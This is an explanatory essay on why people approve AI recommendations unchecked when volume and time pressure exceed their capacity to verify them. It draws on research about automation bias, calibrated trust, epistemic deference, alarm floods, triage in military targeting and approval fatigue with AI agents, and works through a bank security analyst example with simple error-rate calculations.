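# When speed and information overload force people to trust AI

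## The problem and the terms it needs

Many organisations require a person to approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it, such as when the system flags a suspicious payment or marks a shadow on a scan. Engineers call this keeping a human in the loop, and it depends on the person having time to check the output. In many jobs, output arrives faster than anyone could check it, and people approve most of it anyway. Psychologists, philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about how to judge that acceptance and whether "trust" is the right word for it.

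Suppose a security analyst at a bank reviews alerts from a program that watches the bank's network for possible intrusions. With each alert, the program recommends either closing it as harmless or passing it to the response team. To check a recommendation properly, she has to open the login records, see what else the account did that day and perhaps call its owner, which takes about five minutes. She has so many alerts that she can spend only one minute on each, so she reads the recommendation, glances at the account name and clicks "accept". The bank's records will show that a person reviewed the alert and agreed with the recommendation.

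She could have clicked for several reasons. She may think highly of the program. She may think it mediocre but be unable to keep up without agreeing with it. She may have worked out that it is nearly always right about this sort of alert and that her time is better spent on other sorts. Or she may have stopped thinking about it some time ago. The click looks the same in every case, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from inferring a state of mind from it.

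The analyst is an *operator*, the person who must accept, change or reject a system's output. The program is a *decision-support system*, software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation. The analyst's *checking capacity* is the number of outputs she can properly examine in a given time, here twelve an hour.

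### Reliance and trust

*Reliance* is behaviour. A person relies on an output when she acts as if it were right, whatever she thinks of it. The analyst does this every time she closes an alert because the program recommended closing it. *Trust* is an attitude towards whoever or whatever one relies on. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition later researchers still use, describes it as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. An analyst who sleeps well because the program is watching the network trusts it in this sense, though philosophers dispute whether trust requires something more.

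Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See arranged these meanings in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour.

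Workload, time pressure and an operator's confidence in her own skill can all affect whether her use of automation matches her trust in it. Lee and See describe an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to engage it. Time pressure has the opposite effect on the analyst, pushing her to agree with the machine because agreeing takes one click and disagreeing responsibly takes five minutes. In both cases haste favours the quicker option, so the choice doesn't show whether the operator trusts the automation.

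Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) describe a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions, and point out that this reliance may or may not come from trust. They call it "reliance without trust" when the user has little or no trust. This describes an analyst who has twice warned her manager that the program misses stolen passwords, but keeps accepting its recommendations because the queue must be empty by six. Trust can also occur without reliance. Her colleague thinks the program is excellent, but a bank rule requires him to investigate every alert on a director's account by hand, so he does not rely on it for those accounts.

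Reliance is *forced* when the person has no acceptable way to check, delay, refuse or pass on the decision. The analyst could always leave the alert alone, but that isn't an acceptable option if she would lose her job or let a real intrusion continue. Reliance is *justified* when the available evidence about how the system performs on cases of this kind supports it. Suppose an audit found the program right about 998 of 1,000 alerts triggered by forgotten passwords. Accepting its recommendation on the next such alert is justified, even if that recommendation turns out to be wrong. Forced reliance can be justified or unjustified.

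A stricter standard has become common in research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies that count reliance as appropriate only when people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. This standard improves on simply counting agreements. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will be right nearly all the time, but as Raees and Papangelis observe, she is merely complying. However, telling good output from bad usually requires checking it, and the analyst fails this standard because she cannot check most of the output she receives. She may still meet the standard of justified reliance, since evidence about a whole class of alerts can substitute for inspecting each one.

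*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the system can do. The idea has a long history in automation research, and Lee and See gave it the form that most people now use. They plot a person's trust against the system's capability, and the two match along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead people to use automation where it does not work (they call this misuse). The area below is distrust, which can lead people to reject automation that would have helped them (disuse). The analyst's trust is well calibrated if she has high confidence in a program that is right about nearly everything, or low confidence in a poor one.

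A single overall level of trust is too coarse, however, and Lee and See add two refinements. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a program that errs once in ten alerts about as much as one that errs once in a thousand has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. The analyst might trust the program on forgotten passwords and distrust it on theft by employees, or trust it less in the week after the bank changes its login software. When she has only a minute per alert, making these distinctions may be her most useful skill, since it helps her choose the few alerts to check fully.

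Lee and See hold that trust draws on information about a system's performance (what it does and has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). An analyst who checks almost nothing sees very little of the program's performance. She learns of its mistakes only when one causes trouble or somebody else checks. Yet Lee and See also say that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. Trust is therefore hardest for her to calibrate in the conditions where it is most useful to her.

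### Ways of getting it wrong

*Automation bias* is the best-known name for what might be going wrong at the analyst's desk. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on her group's work on automated aids, the psychologist Linda Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong directive. For example, an analyst closes an alert on the program's recommendation, even though her screen shows the same account logging in from Lagos and Oslo ten minutes apart. In an *error of omission*, the system gives no warning and the person does nothing. For example,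 an account copies thousands of files in plain view on the analyst's dashboard, but no alert appears and she doesn't stop it.

Skitka counts it as an error of commission when people follow a directive despite contrary indications, or without verifying it against other available information. By the second criterion, almost every wrong recommendation the analyst accepts will be an error of commission, because the login records were there and she did not open them. But checking them takes five minutes each time, so they may not have been available to her in practice. It seems better to keep the term automation bias for cases where the operator has the contrary evidence or could easily get it. Otherwise, using the term blames her judgement for errors that her schedule may have caused.

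*Complacency* is monitoring a system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. For example, an analyst is complacent if she has ten minutes for every alert but no longer opens the login records because the program has been right all month. Researchers disagree on how far complacency differs from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats them as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) notes the disagreement, then uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity. The distinction is worth keeping when assigning blame, because an operator can monitor a system complacently for a year without it making a mistake, whereas automation bias appears in how she responds to a particular cue or the absence of one.

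*Overconfidence* is being surer than the facts warrant. An operator can be overconfident about the system or about her own ability to catch its errors. In the first case, the analyst believes that the program never misses a stolen password, when it misses one in twenty. In the second, she believes that she would notice a badly wrong recommendation in her one-minute glance, when the signs are in records she never opens. An operator who knows the system is unreliable can still be overconfident in the second way, and accept its output calmly because she trusts herself to catch its errors.

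Romeo and Conti, summarising earlier reviews, list confidence in one's own decisions among the things that reduce reliance on outside support. Confidence in one's ability to spot a machine's errors is different, and could just as well increase reliance by making a quick acceptance feel like a review.

People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting a system's output even though it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, give the example of a commuter who leaves her usual route on a hunch, arrives twenty minutes late and shrugs it off. If her satellite navigation had made the same mistake, she might well hesitate to use it again. The bank's analyst would show the same aversion if the program wrongly closed one serious alert and she responded by spending a month overriding its recommendations with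 worse guesses. A high rate of overrides is therefore little evidence of how good her oversight is, since she may be correcting errors or adding them.

### Too much, and too little time

The analyst's difficulty has two parts, which people don't distinguish in everyday speech. *Information overload* means having too much to examine, and *time pressure*, in her case, means having too little time for each item.

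Management researchers have defined overload in several ways, which Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, collect in a table. The classic version is an inequality:

information-processing requirements > information-processing capacity

By one definition, information overload occurs when the information a person must take in to complete a task (the requirements) exceeds the amount she can work into her decision (her capacity). Another definition measures both in time, so overload occurs when processing the information takes more time than is available. Some researchers add that the kind of information matters as well as the amount, because ambiguous or unfamiliar material takes up more capacity. Others identify overload by how people feel, looking for stress and confusion. Many of these researchers expect decisions to follow an inverted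 U, improving as information is added up to a point and then getting worse.

Overload and time pressure can occur separately in practice, although they are nearly the same thing when overload is defined in terms of time. An accountant with a free month and four thousand pages of contracts may have time to read every page but still be unable to keep enough of the contents in mind to see that two clauses conflict. She is overloaded without being under time pressure, and another month might not help her much. An anaesthetist who sees one number drop and has ten seconds to act is under time pressure but has very little to take in, so removing information from his screen would not give him more time.

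Information overload and time pressure combine at the analyst's desk. She could deal with any single alert in five minutes, but she has to clear the queue before her shift ends, so each new alert leaves less time for the others. A high volume of work creates time pressure whenever the deadline is fixed and every item must be handled. If the program attaches a page of explanation to each recommendation, it may make matters worse, because she has more to read in the same time.

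The time pressure people feel can change even when their deadline doesn't. *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, describes time constraints as deadlines, often ones that people set for themselves or have imposed on them, and treats the perception of pressure as something that needs its own models. On her first day, the analyst tries to check everything and feels that a minute is desperately short. A year later, she only reads the recommendation and clicks, so a minute is plenty. She has the same deadline and a proper check still takes as long, but she may no longer feel hurried. Asking operators whether they feel rushed can therefore miss the ones who have given up checking.

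There are three main explanations for her click. She may trust the program more than its record, or her own ability to catch its mistakes, justifies. She may have no acceptable alternative to accepting, whatever she thinks of the program, because of the speed and volume of the work. Or she may be acting reasonably, since when time is limited and the program is usually right, accepting most of its output unchecked may be the best thing she can do.

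## The view that operators trust too much

The case against operators is strongest when they followed the machine despite having contrary evidence in front of them. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared how crews in a flight simulator handled an engine emergency with two kinds of electronic checklist and with the traditional paper one. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who had it, 75% did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25% of those with a paper checklist made the same mistake.

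A quarter of the paper group still shut down the wrong engine, so the emergency itself was confusing, but the error was three times as common with the automated checklist. Mosier and colleagues concluded that making a checklist more automatic discourages crews from gathering information. They worried that pilots would neglect the instruments if a checklist encouraged them to read the aircraft's state from it instead, or if they were asked to carry out the steps from memory. A pilot working from memory can neglect the instruments without trusting a computer, so trust in machines may not be the whole explanation.

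Skitka ran a simpler simulation with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The pilots arguably had no reason to doubt the checklist, but Skitka told these students that their aid could fail and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the hundred events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without one missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

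In a follow-up study, adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling participants that they must verify every directive. Explaining how people over-rely on such aids helped a little. Participants who heard the explanation obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those who had the standard training.

The aid still helped overall. In the first study, people who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the hundred events, compared with 84 for people without it. Critics fault its users for not checking the gauges, which would have revealed its mistakes.

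### Whether operators look at the evidence

Psychologists have two main explanations for these errors, which differ over what operators do with evidence that the aid is wrong. *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", or in other words a mental shortcut. On this account, people save effort where they can, and an aid that is usually right saves them a lot. They can rely on it without thinking especially well of it. The students in Skitka's experiment guessed that their aid's directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed its mistakes. If the shortcut account is right, most operators who follow wrong advice will not have looked at the evidence against it.

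In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both automation bias and complacency to overtrust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and others in which most participants initially expected an automated aid to do far better than a human one. When the experimenters explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. An operator who trusts a machine this much may not check it. She may also check, see that the evidence contradicts the machine, and follow it anyway because she thinks it is more likely to be right, which the shortcut account doesn't predict.

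Skitka tested the two explanations by making sure people saw the conflicting evidence. She gave 70 students a written scenario, modelled on the 1992 engine fire, in which the flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Each student chose between the two sources 18 times, and each time Skitka stated how reliable each source was. If people discount gauges in favour of computers, the students should have tended to follow the computer. Their choices averaged 0.01, where +1 meant following the computer and −1 meant following the gauges. Most students followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that the people in her simulations had failed to check, rather than checking and then dismissing what they saw. The students' task was easier than a real operator's, though, because real instruments do not state their reliability and the students had nothing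 else to do.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came closer to real work by recording what people looked at. Their 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall the readings when the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly say why he had followed it.

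It is hard to judge operators by their records, because a log of clicks would show a complete check even for the four who looked without taking anything in. These four also fit the shortcut account better than the overtrust account, since they avoided the effort of thinking about what was on the screen.

Still, the explanations are compatible, because trusting a machine is one reason to pay less attention to it. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in some of Skitka's work, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience when the contrary evidence was easy to see. When people had to look for the evidence, attention and effort mattered much more. Romeo and Conti, reviewing 35 studies, confirm some of the older findings about trust and attention and add other influences, including the operator's expertise and understanding of AI, and how hard the output is to verify.

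### Negligence and deference

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, of Delft University of Technology, draw a moral distinction from this psychological disagreement. *Weak automation bias* is acting on a machine's cue, or on the absence of one, without trying to check it against accessible evidence. *Strong automation bias* is following the machine after attending to evidence that contradicts it.

They regard weak bias as a form of negligence. A negligent person need not intend harm, but she takes less care than the situation demands and exposes other people to a risk she could have avoided. She is to blame because she had access to the evidence, her job required her to use it, and she ought to have known better. The charge is serious only when the stakes are high, as in medicine.

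Their example is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and others, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with prescribing without the software. This was partly because the students consulted less of the information that could have verified the advice. Task difficulty is unlikely to explain the errors, since these were the simpler scenarios. However, no patient was at risk, and students may be more careful on a ward.

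Strong bias is harder to document. Only one of Manzey's 88 students clearly showed it. Jovchevski and colleagues point to an experiment in which pathologists sometimes gave up their own correct estimates for an AI's wrong ones, and to a trust game that Klingbeil and others ran in 2024. Players in the game saw a stranger's earlier choices, judged how likely he was to cooperate, and decided whether to cooperate with him. In the fourth of six rounds, some players also received advice, which the experimenters attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Among players who had judged the stranger very likely not to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when told that an AI advised it. Advice from the supposed expert had no significant effect.

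These players had evidence and their own judgement, and many of them set both aside because of a label. This is good evidence that they deferred to the AI, but weaker evidence that they were biased. A player who believes that AI is good at predicting strangers has some reason to change her mind, and whether she trusts it too much depends on how good it is. The comparison with the expert suggests that people gave the AI's advice special weight, and it is hard to see what in the game would justify that.

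### What is wrong with deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues call what these players did *epistemic deference*, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own only because of its source. They think deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify in a reasonable amount of time, if at all. They object to it when someone has seen enough to judge that the output is wrong.

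Jovchevski and colleagues object partly because deference damages the operator's autonomy. According to *procedural* theories of autonomy, a person acts autonomously when her actions come in the right way from her own beliefs and desires. This requires that she not act on beliefs she could easily see are incompatible. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine an experienced radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. He notices that the nodule has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked for years, knows that both are warning signs, and judges that the nodule is probably not benign. But he discharges the patient anyway because he regards the software as a higher authority. He isn't acting autonomously, because he has acted against his own judgement.

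They concede that this argument works only if the radiologist is confident enough. If he is undecided and trusts the software more than himself, he is acting on his own beliefs when he follows it. One can take this concession further than they do, because even the confident radiologist believes that the software is the better judge. If that belief outweighs what he saw on the scan, then on balance he thinks the nodule is benign, and there is no contradiction.

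Their argument about undecided operators rests on the ability to revise one's beliefs. Evidence that an output is wrong should usually lower an operator's trust in the system that produced it. One mistake need not lower it much, since any generally reliable system will sometimes err. But if an operator repeatedly abandons correct judgements for wrong outputs and her trust never changes, they argue, we eventually have reason to doubt that she is still using that ability. This seems right about long habits of deference, though we can conclude little from it about a single case. The argument also assumes that operators find out about the errors, which the bank's analyst seldom does.

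*Substantive* theories of autonomy also require a person to have certain beliefs or attitudes, which may include regarding herself as entitled to decide. Jovchevski and colleagues think that strong bias is a sign that an operator has lost this attitude, and they attribute the loss to her workplace. If she must write a long justification whenever she departs from a recommendation, she will do so less often. She then gets less practice at judging for herself, and her skill and confidence decline. Computers' reputation for objectivity makes this worse. In a 1998 experiment, 84 students rated identical advice as more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system than when they thought it came from a person.

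This is the most realistic of the autonomy arguments, but it moves much of the blame away from the operator. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves describe strong bias as a distortion in how authority is distributed between people and machines, not just an individual failure. If an employer's rules wore down the operator's confidence, it is odd to blame her alone for the result.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with their claim that deference produced by institutional pressure is not automation bias. Their example is a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could predict behaviour but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Yet the same pressure could lead one judge to follow software she distrusts and, over several years, cause another to lose confidence in her own judgment. On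 their account only the second judge is biased, but nobody could tell from the rulings which judge was which.

The rest of their objection concerns the people the decision affects. It starts from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics argue that letting a machine decide whom to kill disrespects human dignity, because a machine cannot appreciate what a life is worth. Putting a person in the loop answers this criticism only if she exercises judgement. She must be able to justify the decision with reasons specific to the case, such as what the scan shows. An operator who saw contrary evidence and deferred can say only that the system has generally been reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues think this is not enough when someone's fundamental interests are at stake. An operator may still agree with the machine, provided she has reflected on the case and made the decision her own. They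 also suggest that an error made through strong bias is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine that had openly been given the decision.

This last claim has some merit. People who hear that a human reviewed their case will assume that she thought about it, and a fully automatic system would at least not mislead them in that way. But the duty is less convincing as an account of what a patient is owed. A patient presumably wants the diagnosis that is most likely to be right. If the software has a better record than the radiologist on scans where they disagree, that record is relevant to her case, and he would not be helping her by ignoring it to exercise his own judgement. However, he may be able to infer very little about the disputed scans from a good general record.

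### The operator who doubts herself

An anonymous reviewer of the paper raised the related objection that experiments on automation bias often do not control for how confident people were in their own answers. Some participants who seem strongly biased may have been unsure of themselves and sensibly preferred a system that had worked well for them. Only people who follow the machine while confident that it is wrong would then count as biased, and a sceptic may doubt that there are any.

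Jovchevski and colleagues reply that an operator's confidence in herself has no bearing on whether her trust is calibrated. Low self-confidence may cause her to trust a system too much, but it does not make the system any better. They describe a loan officer assessing a small-business owner whose income is irregular but legitimate. He thinks she is probably creditworthy, though he is not confident. An AI scoring system labels her high-risk. He knows that its training data contain too few gig workers, yet he defers to it because it has generally been accurate. They say that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased regardless of his confidence, because he had good reason not to trust the system that much in this case.

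Some invented numbers show how much depends on what the officer knows. Suppose that every applicant either will or will not repay, that the officer is 60% sure of his own answer, that the system is right about 90% of applicants, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the probability that it is the system is:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

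He should defer. Now suppose that the system is right about only 55% of applicants with irregular incomes. The probability becomes:

(0.4 × 0.55) / (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45) ≈ 0.45

He should now keep his own answer, even though he is no surer of it than before. His mistake was to rely on the system's general record when he had reason to think the system did worse on applicants like this one. In Lee and See's terms, his trust lacked specificity.

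The loan officer's case therefore shows that self-doubt does not excuse every act of deference, but a doubtful operator need not be biased if she defers when she has no particular reason to distrust the system. In the first calculation, she would be wrong to insist on her own answer. One bad outcome does not prove bias either, since the system in that calculation is wrong in about one disagreement in seven and deferring to it is still the better policy. The objection leaves room for strong automation bias, but it probably rules out many of the cases that experimenters would otherwise count.

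### Where the charge stops

Jovchevski and colleagues count an operator as biased only if the contrary evidence was accessible to her. They mean that someone with the expertise her role requires could have recognised it as contradictory with her best mental effort. Evidence that was technically available does not count if the operator's workload or the software's design made it unreasonably hard to reach. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. So, on their account, if Israeli analysts had no time to verify the targets that the Lavender system proposed in Gaza, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system and not to automation bias.

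The criticism that operators trust too much therefore does not apply to most of the bank analyst's alerts, because she has no time to open the login records, but it does apply to the logins from Lagos and Oslo, which were already on her screen.

Many operators will fall somewhere between these cases. Parasuraman and Manzey list workload and time constraints among the factors that affect how much automation bias occurs, and Romeo and Conti report from an earlier review that cognitive overload is the main thing that stops people from verifying a machine's output. A somewhat heavy workload may therefore make an operator more biased, while a much heavier one means her errors no longer count as bias. Jovchevski and colleagues do not say how heavy a workload must be to become unreasonable. Even the pilots in the simulated engine fire are a debatable case, since they had the right instruments in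 front of them but were also handling an emergency.

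## The view that speed and volume leave no choice

Other writers think the workload explains most of this acceptance. They argue that organisations often put a person in charge of a machine she has no practical way to check, and the work leaves her no choice but to accept its output. If they are right, a more careful or suspicious operator would accept nearly as much.

### Supervising a faster machine

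*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic version of this argument. It describes industrial control rooms where engineers had automated as much as they could, leaving operators to do the tasks nobody knew how to automate and to watch everything else.

Some of her worries concern boredom. Citing earlier studies of vigilance, she says that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (Four of Manzey's students did much the same when they opened the readings and took nothing in.)

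Bainbridge's more serious point is about speed, and it applies to busy operators too. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person can, consider more factors and apply more exact criteria. That is usually why they installed the computer. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge broadly whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet if managers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

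This is too strong as a general rule, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve may take a minute to check. The argument is strongest when checking means repeating much of the work, as it does for the bank's analyst, who has to go back to the login records. It also applies only to checking in real time. An auditor could examine a sample of last week's alerts, but by then any intruder would have been inside the network for a week.

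Bainbridge also says that for an operator to really check the computer's decisions, the computer would have to use methods and criteria the operator can follow, and work at a rate the operator can keep up with, even if this made it less efficient. Few buyers are likely to want that, since speed is a large part of what they are paying for.

### What one operator can check

The analyst's queue shows how little may depend on her diligence. She receives 60 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, so she can check 12 of them, or 20%. Suppose that 4% of the recommendations are wrong, which makes 2.4 errors an hour. Suppose also that she picks the 12 at random and that a proper check reveals 80% of the errors among them. The number of errors that get past her each hour is:

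2.4 − (2.4 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 2.0

In an eight-hour shift she catches about three errors and misses about sixteen. Even if she caught every error in the records she opened, she would still miss 1.9 an hour.

Now suppose that an upgrade makes the program four times as accurate, and the bank responds by using it on four times as many alerts. The analyst gets 240 recommendations an hour, of which 1% are wrong, so there are still 2.4 errors. But her 12 checks now cover only 5% of the queue:

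2.4 − (2.4 × 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 2.3

She catches less than one error per shift. The program has improved greatly and the bank is covering more of its network, but her review now adds almost nothing because of the extra volume. If the queue had stayed at 60 an hour, the upgrade would have cut the errors getting past her to about 0.5.

These figures depend on her choosing at random. If she spots doubtful cases well enough that half of the errors fall among the 12 she checks, about 1.4 errors an hour get through in the original queue instead of 2.0. Choosing well therefore helps much more than checking perfectly, which would stop only 0.1 more errors an hour.

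The calculation shows that she cannot check every alert, but this alone does not force her to rely on the AI. She could send all 48 unchecked alerts to the response team, but the team could not get through them all, and most would probably be harmless.

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with a similar problem for decades. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, sets a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes. An operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, act on it and see the plant recover. More than two alarms in ten minutes is poor, and more than ten is a "flood", which the guidance defines as a rate greater than the operator can effectively manage. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in that condition. The analyst gets ten every ten minutes,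 which keeps her at the flood threshold all day.

The comparison is rough because the benchmarks are for large plants with central control rooms, and the Centre tells other industries to adjust them. A plant alarm also requires action, whereas many of the analyst's alerts need only a click. Under the guidance, managers facing too high a rate should find the alarms that repeat needlessly and, if that fails, review the whole list. Treating overload this way, as a defect in the alarm system, supports the view that operators are not to blame, but it also means assuming that someone can fix the defect.

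### Options that never reach the operator

The calculations above assume that every error is in the queue. But a system that decides what goes into the queue can also leave something out, and checking every recommendation would not reveal the omission.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes this problem in military targeting. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command. In his opening example, aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, a screen is full of structures and heat signatures, and an AI system highlights one building. The commander is left to approve that building rather than choose among targets.

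Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. A biased commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because he gives the system's recommendation too much weight. In the triage trap, the system has filtered out the other targets before he looks. Training him to be sceptical might cure the bias, but it would help much less in the trap, where he could doubt the highlighted building but not compare it with anything. Rules about who may authorise a strike don't help, because they depend on whoever decides being able to see the options.

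The distinction is convincing when the commander can't retrieve the missing options, but less so when retrieving them is easy. A commander who has time to call up the rejected targets and could easily do so, but never does, is making an error of omission much like those of Skitka's students. Talbert avoids this difficulty by defining automation bias as misjudging options that are already visible. If the term also covers such omissions, whether a triage trap is automation bias depends on how long it would take to find what the system left out.

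In one training exercise, Talbert played for the enemy side, whose AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras. The system lost track of a role-player who slipped out of a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise, and it ranked that camera's footage below more promising matches. When another sensor later suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player by a slightly uneven walk. The analyst found the low-ranked footage only because the second sensor gave a reason to look and there was time to do so. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof that the problem is common.

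Commanders relied on other people to narrow their options long before AI, and Talbert accepts that the failure is old. A commander can ask a staff officer what she ruled out and why. He may be able to get the same information from a ranking system, but only if its designers made it save the rejected options and he has time to read them. Talbert puts most of the blame on institutions that reward speed and treat deliberation as an obstacle. He argues that although the commander may have no real choice when he approves the strike, his superiors chose how the system would work.

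### When decisions outrun people

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, predict what officers will do when decisions come too fast. The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap every chocolate that passes on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they eat the chocolates they can't wrap or hide them in their clothes. The supervisor returns, sees that no unwrapped chocolate has got through, and calls for the belt to go faster.

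Hill and Gerras expect something similar in high-intensity war. With masses of sensors and autonomous weapons, people will have to make more complex decisions faster, and their delays will add up because each late decision makes the next more out of date. An overwhelmed officer can seek help, give up or improvise. Hill and Gerras think most will improvise, because help will be scarce when everyone is overwhelmed and giving up goes against military culture.

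An officer might approve recommendations in bundles, so that one decision covers many smaller ones that nobody has examined. He might accept recommendations without the scrutiny that procedure requires, as some users of Israel's Lavender system reportedly did. Or he might change the system's settings without permission, for instance by marking decisions as less urgent, reducing the information on his screen or letting the AI handle more cases alone. Each of these relieves his backlog but may cause trouble in other parts of the system that depend on his decisions.

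Hill and Gerras attribute this behaviour to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their actions don't fit their beliefs. Their argument hardly depends on this, because an officer who felt no discomfort would still have a queue to clear.

The supervisor in the story checks the work by looking for unwrapped chocolates, but the workers have hidden these, the only evidence that the belt is too fast. A bank that counts cleared alerts could make the same mistake with its analyst. She clicks through 60 alerts an hour, so the load looks manageable, and her managers may see no reason not to send her 240.

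This forecast is supported by a psychological theory, a comedy and the remarks of two Israeli intelligence officers. Some older evidence counts against it. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 article by Sinaiko about people who shared the job of assigning tasks with a computer. They were willing to let the computer do most of it when loads were light, but "much more often stepped in" and overrode it when loads were heavy. She also mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

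So heavy workloads do not automatically make people defer. Bainbridge gives no figures for either case, but both make sense if the operators trusted their own ability more than the machine's and could take over quickly, whereas the analyst's quicker option is to agree.

### Whether overseeing weakens the overseer

So far the operator has known how to check the output and has only lacked the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that she may also lose the ability. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and testing software, with little human direction. The person who gives an agent a task usually has to supervise it too. She must judge whether each step is safe, keep track of the overall plan and remember what the agent has already done, while it produces plans and results faster than she can properly review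 them. Agents also keep asking for permission to continue, and after enough requests people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues call this *approval fatigue*.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, reports that experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts. For example, they treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The study describes these shortcuts as ways of handling trade-offs and working around the difficulties of oversight. If so, developers take them more because of the demands of the job than because they have faith in the agent.

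Over months and years, relying on AI may also weaken people's ability to check it. Bainbridge observed that skills fade when people don't use them. She warned that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on what they had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task get less practice at looking for evidence, doubting what they read and noticing when something is odd. Beginners may never become good enough at the task to judge the agent's work.

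An overloaded employer might not notice this happening. Suppose that a year of clicking halves the share of errors the analyst catches in a proper check, from 80% to 40%. In the original queue of 60 an hour, the errors getting past her would rise only from 2.0 to 2.2, because she checks so little. But if the bank then cut her queue to 12 an hour so that she could check everything, she would miss about 0.3 errors an hour instead of 0.1, so the extra time alone would not restore her earlier accuracy.

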